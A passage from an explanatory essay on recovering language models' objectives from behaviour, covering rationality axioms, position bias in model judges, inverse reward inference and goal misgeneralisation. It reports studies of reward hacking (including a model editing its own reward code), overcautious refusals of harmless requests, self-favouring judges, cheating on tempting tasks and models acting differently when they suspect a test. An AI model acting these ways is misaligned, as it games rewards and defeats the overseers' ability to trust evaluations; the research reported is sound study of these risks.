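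To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. On portfolios that were not in the training data, they recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046. Rust could not run this test on Zurcher, because he had no known values for Zurcher's objective to compare with his estimates. The result shows that the method works when the objective has the assumed form, which the training ensured here.

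All twelve models answered without writing out their reasoning beforehand. In a small follow-up, Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 (8B), their estimates imply that being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 points with it. These were small models prompted to explain themselves, so models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

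### Budgets, gambles and forced choices

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with older tools from economics. The researchers gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, then checked its purchases against GARP. They ran this test 100 times in each of four settings: risky assets, payments now or later, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. In each setting, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no violation. Afriat's efficiency index averaged at least 0.997 in every setting, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people given the same task. The model was unlikely to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random failed the test.

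The result depended on how the prompt stated the prices. When Chen and colleagues changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", the index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. The budgets had not changed, so a buyer with a stable utility function would have chosen the same way. Offering eleven ready-made bundles instead of a free choice lowered the index to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by less.

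Adding an age, sex, ethnicity or level of education to the prompt made no difference to GPT-3.5's consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning professional roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That is sensible, but it means the theory's "one agent" may be a model together with its instructions.

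In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four standard axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the gambles are otherwise identical. Models that reasoned before answering complied more than models that didn't, which often failed. This seems to conflict with the high scores Buchanan and Foster found for models that didn't reason, but those scores come from a narrow task and from choices already corrected for order.

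With reasoning on and no further instructions, a small Qwen model almost always took the gamble when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure payment. When the prompt asked the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled. An observer could infer different attitudes to risk from the same model, depending on the prompt.

A model's choice can also contradict its written reasoning. In one transcript that Tak and colleagues publish, the model was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that it has no preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30, which is consistent with preferring more money.

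Mantas Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the strongest claims that language models have coherent values. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. They reported that the models' preferences were largely consistent, and more so in larger and more capable models. Critics reply that it is easy to fit a utility function well to a fixed list of outcomes, and that the fit may not extend to new ones.

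Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying the statements. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote six more versions of each, three better and three worse. To use a made-up example, the versions might run from a species surviving only in zoos to the species thriving across its old range. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A to B after A improves, so a better version should never have a lower win rate than a worse one.

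Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never fell. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they picked it about 97% of the time when comparing two versions directly. Larger models did not consistently do better. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest when all three used reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't always make preferences more coherent. It raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25% to 58% for the smallest, from 54% to 74% for the middle one, and from 41% to 59% for the largest, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's hybrid model from 79.5% to 70.7%.

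The measure is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. One small dip fails a whole sequence, which helps explain why GLM-4.5's base model passed only 10% of the time even though its win rates mostly rose. But a model that rejected every version would pass, because its win rate would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the versions, had the highest score, 80%, but its average win rates were flat, and only 58% of its sequences showed a significant trend, the lowest share of any model. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a fitted utility function will predict choices about new statements, but its scores are a poor way to rank models by coherence.

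### Language models as judges

A rater compares responses that differ in hundreds of ways, rather than portfolios that differ in two numbers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges of chatbot answers and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46%, and an early Claude model 24%.

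To reduce position bias, developers can ask the model for a verdict with the responses in each order and average the results, as Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google did in 2023. The result depends on whether they average logits or probabilities. Suppose response A is better by 1 logit and the first position adds 2 to the logit of whichever response is there. A's logit is then 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. Averaging the logits recovers the true difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring A, while averaging the probabilities gives about 61%.

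| | A listed first | B listed first | Average | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of picking A | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of picking A | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the true gap, while averaging the probabilities loses more than half of it. But averaging the log-odds works fully only if the position effect is the same for every pair, and Buchanan and Foster found that it varied with the portfolios on offer.

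Yi Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges can also produce cycles when comparing different chatbots' answers. A ranking based on comparisons with a single baseline chatbot then depends on which baseline the developers pick. The almost perfect transitivity of the portfolio choices evidently doesn't carry over to judging text.

Some language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Training that improved this recognition also increased the preference, so the preference is unlikely to be explained simply by the summaries being better. In AI feedback, the rater is often an earlier version of the assistant or a closely related model, so this preference could reward the assistant for keeping the style these models share.

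Mistakes that the rater and the assistant share are harder to deal with. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the assistant writes that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe and the rater has the same false belief, the rater will approve, and training will reinforce the claim. Reversing the order of the responses or testing for cycles won't reveal the error, because the rater can apply a false belief consistently.

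AI feedback can still work well. Lee and colleagues trained one model to summarise text using human comparisons and another using comparisons made by a language model. People preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback model's 71% of the time. But people can easily judge a short summary, so the experiment is weaker evidence that AI feedback works for tasks in which the rater's errors are hard to spot.

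### Consistency without an owner

Andrews proposes using the economists' axioms to evaluate language models and, possibly, to train them. A program would generate problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for inconsistency, without needing the correct answers. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of rain tomorrow and a 50% probability of no rain. At those odds, someone could sell the model a bet that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it doesn't, for a total price of 55 cents. The seller would gain 5 cents whatever the weather, so the model's answers are inconsistent.

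The same method works for purchases, with GARP as the test and Afriat's index as the measure. Because the axioms are necessary and sufficient, no further test of the same purchases can reject a model that passes. The index sometimes misses violations, as in the coffee-and-tea example with equal prices, but Andrews proves that drawing prices independently at random from a continuous range removes this problem. Another version uses choices between assets that pay out in different circumstances to test whether beliefs and preferences fit together.

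Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that adding such a penalty to training could interfere with the optimisation in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also object that the efficiency index is sensitive to how researchers design the test. They instead trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP. The training cut its error in predicting real people's choices by 17% to 31%, although only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Their model forecasts numerical series, so the experiment doesn't show whether either approach would improve a language model.

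Andrews states that coherence does not ensure good aims. A model can satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function, so developers would still need other evidence about what it favours. Passing also doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. A program that spends half its budget on each of any two goods satisfies GARP at all prices, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities.

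The axioms also do not show where an objective came from. The two versions of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained were both highly consistent, scoring at least 0.8 on all six tests, but the researchers had chosen the models' attitudes to risk. In AI feedback, consistent picks could likewise come from the written principles or from the rater's own training. Developers can learn more by changing one of these at a time. If they reverse a principle and the picks reverse too, the picks probably follow the principle. If they keep the principles and replace the rater, any change in the picks must come from the rater.

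Sometimes there may be no objective to trace. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment with the question reworded as a compact list. None of the wordings expressed a view about risk, but the estimated β for the original Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. That drop is enough to switch the favoured portfolio in the earlier example from safe to risky. The model still passed every test of monotonicity and transitivity with the new wording.

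## Can a trained language model's objective be recovered from its behaviour?

Buchanan and Foster could check their method because they had trained a known attitude to risk into two copies of Llama. RLHF allows the same kind of check on a larger scale. The developer has the reward model used to train the language model, so a researcher can infer a reward from the language model's behaviour and compare it with that reward model.

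A researcher can also give a language model the same prompt a thousand times, or change one word and try again, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. The reference model shows how the model behaved before training. If the trained model is at the penalised optimum, DPO's formula gives the reward for each response, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much training changed the response's probability.

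A similar formula covers models trained by imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log-probability of each token equals the task reward plus a shaping term. But both formulas return a reward for any model, including one that isn't maximising anything.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the objectives of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then, using a version of Ng and Russell's margin rule, they looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model well above toxic text from the original one.

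The first test of the inferred reward was whether it could sort toxic sentences from harmless ones, which it did with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The second was whether it worked as a training signal. In the smaller model, RLHF with the true reward had cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and RLHF with the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%. In the larger model, the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and to 22.3% with the inferred one. The larger model's result is weak evidence, because RLHF with the true reward had hardly changed its toxicity.

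Sorting accuracy is a doubtful measure of recovery. The inferred rewards sorted text slightly better than the classifier used to train the models, so they did not reproduce that classifier. The researchers also put toxic text on one side of each comparison and non-toxic text on the other, so the method could learn to recognise toxicity regardless of how the trained model behaved.

When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues propose using a drop like this to detect faulty training. This could work, but measuring the model's toxicity would reveal the same fault more directly.

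*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) also measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. It used models of up to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs of completions for each model, always counting the trained model's completion as better than the original model's. The method gives extra weight to "failures", the cases that the inferred reward gets wrong or barely separates. It can find these from the inferred reward's narrow margins or with the help of toxicity labels.

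The table gives their results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using the entropy approach. The sorting score, F1, is 1 for perfect sorting. The distance is 0 when two rewards agree apart from scale and an added constant, and 2 when they are exact opposites.

| Method | Sorting score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found from narrow margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |
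| Extra weight on failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The version that sorted best was further from the true reward than the plain method, although the paper's text says that version came closest. The closest version used toxicity labels, which a researcher investigating an unknown objective would not have.

Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. A smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward, and the wider margins come from the researchers' rule, not from the model's behaviour. The new rewards were still more useful for training. When a model was retrained with them, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

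### From a recovered reward to reward hacking

The most thorough of these experiments is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B against five known reward models, one at a time. For each trained model, a separate network then saw one of its responses alongside four from the baseline and learned to pick out the trained model's. A network that does this as well as possible scores each response by

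log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

plus a constant for each prompt. At the penalised optimum, this is the true reward divided by β. Away from the optimum it is only a measure of how the two models differ.

The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 84% to 88% of pairs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. Beigi and colleagues also retrained Llama on each inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare the retrained models with the original trained models. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of these comparisons, where 50% would be an even split. The baseline without RLHF won 18%.

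DPO did slightly better in the same test, at 49.6%, without fitting a separate reward model. Similar behaviour in a retrained model is therefore evidence of successful imitation, which Abbeel and Ng had shown does not require the right reward.

Beigi and colleagues wanted a separate reward so that they could examine its components for reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without doing what the developers wanted. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. They looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to the reward on known examples of hacking. In a model that padded its answers, they found 22, including features for restating a point and for adding unnecessary caveats.

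Penalising the suspicious features during further training of an overcautious model reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it uses the inferred reward to change behaviour as intended. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so somebody must already know what to look for.

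### When there is no answer to check

Outside researchers usually can't see the reward models behind commercial systems. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead fitted a model from psychology to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and an expert who tasted it privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model chooses which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the expert would say.

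The psychological model assumes softmax choice with a utility that is a weighted sum of three goals:

- telling the listener the truth about the cake
- making the listener feel good
- appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness

This is Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum again, with features that psychologists chose to explain people.

Murthy and colleagues had no true weights to compare against, so they tested how well the fitted weights predicted held-out answers. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline. They also checked that the weights shifted sensibly when they changed the prompt. For example, telling the models to be informative raised the weight on information. The shifts were larger than those in people given similar instructions.

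They then followed two open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training with different preference data. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data. Some dependence on the starting model is expected even at the exact penalised optimum, because that optimum rescales each response's probability under the reference model. The weights therefore describe how a finished model talks, which depends partly on the model it started from.

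### Does training produce an optimiser?

Inferring a reward from a model's output probabilities assumes that training reached the optimum. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and training can reinforce only the responses that the model generates.

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model samples a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if its reward was above average. If every response i has its own logit, the average push on that logit is

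πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the response's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the model's average reward. Suppose A has a probability of 50% and a reward of 1, and B has almost all the rest and a reward of 0. A third response, C, has a reward of 100, but the model produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. The average push on A is about 0.245 and the push on C is about 0.010, so training favours A about 25 times as strongly.

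In a run of 5,000 samples, C has a 61% chance of never appearing. If C never appears and training raises A's probability to 90%, the log-ratio formula with β = 1 puts C's reward 1.1 below A's, when it is actually 99 above. Responses in a real language model share parameters, so training on one can affect the others, but this isn't guaranteed to lead the model to C.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more broadly that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. Those might include a plan to obtain reward, but they could equally be habits or a goal that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. Similarly, many people avoid addictive drugs even though they know the drugs would strongly stimulate their brain's reward system. On this view, the reward function explains how a model came to behave as it does but doesn't settle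 what, if anything, the model now pursues.

The argument shows that a trained model need not pursue its reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, the first of them by flattery. They then gave it access to the code for its own reward, access it had never had in training. It edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

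### Two objectives that agree in training

A model can also learn to pursue a different objective competently. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known example, from a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

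In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use. Collecting keys had helped the agent earn rewards in training, and its behaviour there could not show whether it had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

These agents are like the two mice in the T-shaped maze, whose preferences differed but whose choices didn't until the chambers changed places. Here, though, the observer knows the reward used in training and could still be wrong about the agent. The coin agent also exposes a problem with both ways of scoring a recovered reward:

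- **Agreement with the true reward.** An observer who infers "reach the coin" gets a perfect score and is wrong about what the agent does when the coin moves.
- **A retrained model that behaves alike.** Training a new agent on "reach the coin" or on "reach the right-hand end" could produce the same behaviour in the original levels, so a match there supports neither over the other.

Moving the coin distinguishes the two objectives, but the toxicity experiments had no equivalent test. A model that avoids hurting people and one that avoids a list of rude words may both score well on ordinary toxic prompts, so a researcher would need prompts on which they behave differently, such as a cruel message in polite language.

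Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This fix works when developers know which two objectives the training data failed to distinguish. Nobody has a list of the objectives that happened to coincide in the training data of a language model trained on millions of varied prompts.

### Is a good description enough?

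One reply is that classical theory was only meant to describe behaviour well. Kalman studied controllers, which have no desires, and Afriat proved only that a consistent shopper buys as if maximising a utility function. Beigi and colleagues similarly say they don't need the exact reward used in training, only one that faithfully explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

This is a reasonable answer to Turner's argument. If a simple reward predicts what a model will do across many situations, it is useful whether or not anything inside the model represents it. The coin experiment remains a problem, because "reach the coin" describes that agent badly once the levels change. Economists such as Todd and Wolpin held their models to this standard of predicting behaviour in new situations when they predicted the effect of a subsidy that no family in their data had received.

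Predicting behaviour in familiar conditions is also less useful for a language model than for a bus manager, because anyone with access to the model can run it on a prompt and see what it does without inferring a reward. An inferred objective becomes useful when running the model would be too slow or too dangerous. For example, researchers can't safely give a model control of a company's bank account to see what it would do, so they build tests that imitate that situation and reason from the results.

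### When the model suspects a test

That reasoning depends on the last of the classical assumptions, that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is watching. This assumption is less safe for language models than for drivers with GPS devices, because the models' training data includes much text about AI testing and test scenarios often look artificial.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being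 tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for inference only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

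An observer who assumes softmax choice with σ = 1 would infer from the 34% cheating rate that Fable 5.2's utility for cheating is 0.7 lower than for honest work, and from the 7% rate that it is 2.6 lower. Neither figure necessarily applies to real use, because the model may have treated the task as a possible test even without the added line.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so observers cannot assume that test results show a best case. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use.

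Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to models guessing what a test measures and sometimes guessing wrong. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. Such guessing may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose. A model that stops cheating after such a hint might care about passing the test, or might have learned from the hint that the user doesn't want shortcuts. These two possibilities could lead to different behaviour when there is no hint.

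In the inverse problem, a model's belief that it is being tested is part of the state. Tests show how the model acts when it holds that belief, and its behaviour can differ in either direction when it doesn't. Querying the model at will doesn't solve this, because every query is another possible test, and more queries only make the estimate of its behaviour under test more precise.

Records of real use, like those Hsu and Arnesen compared with their tests, show how a model behaves outside the laboratory. But researchers can't rearrange users' work to separate two objectives the way Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. They have to wait for a real situation in which the objectives conflict, and the model's choice then has real consequences.
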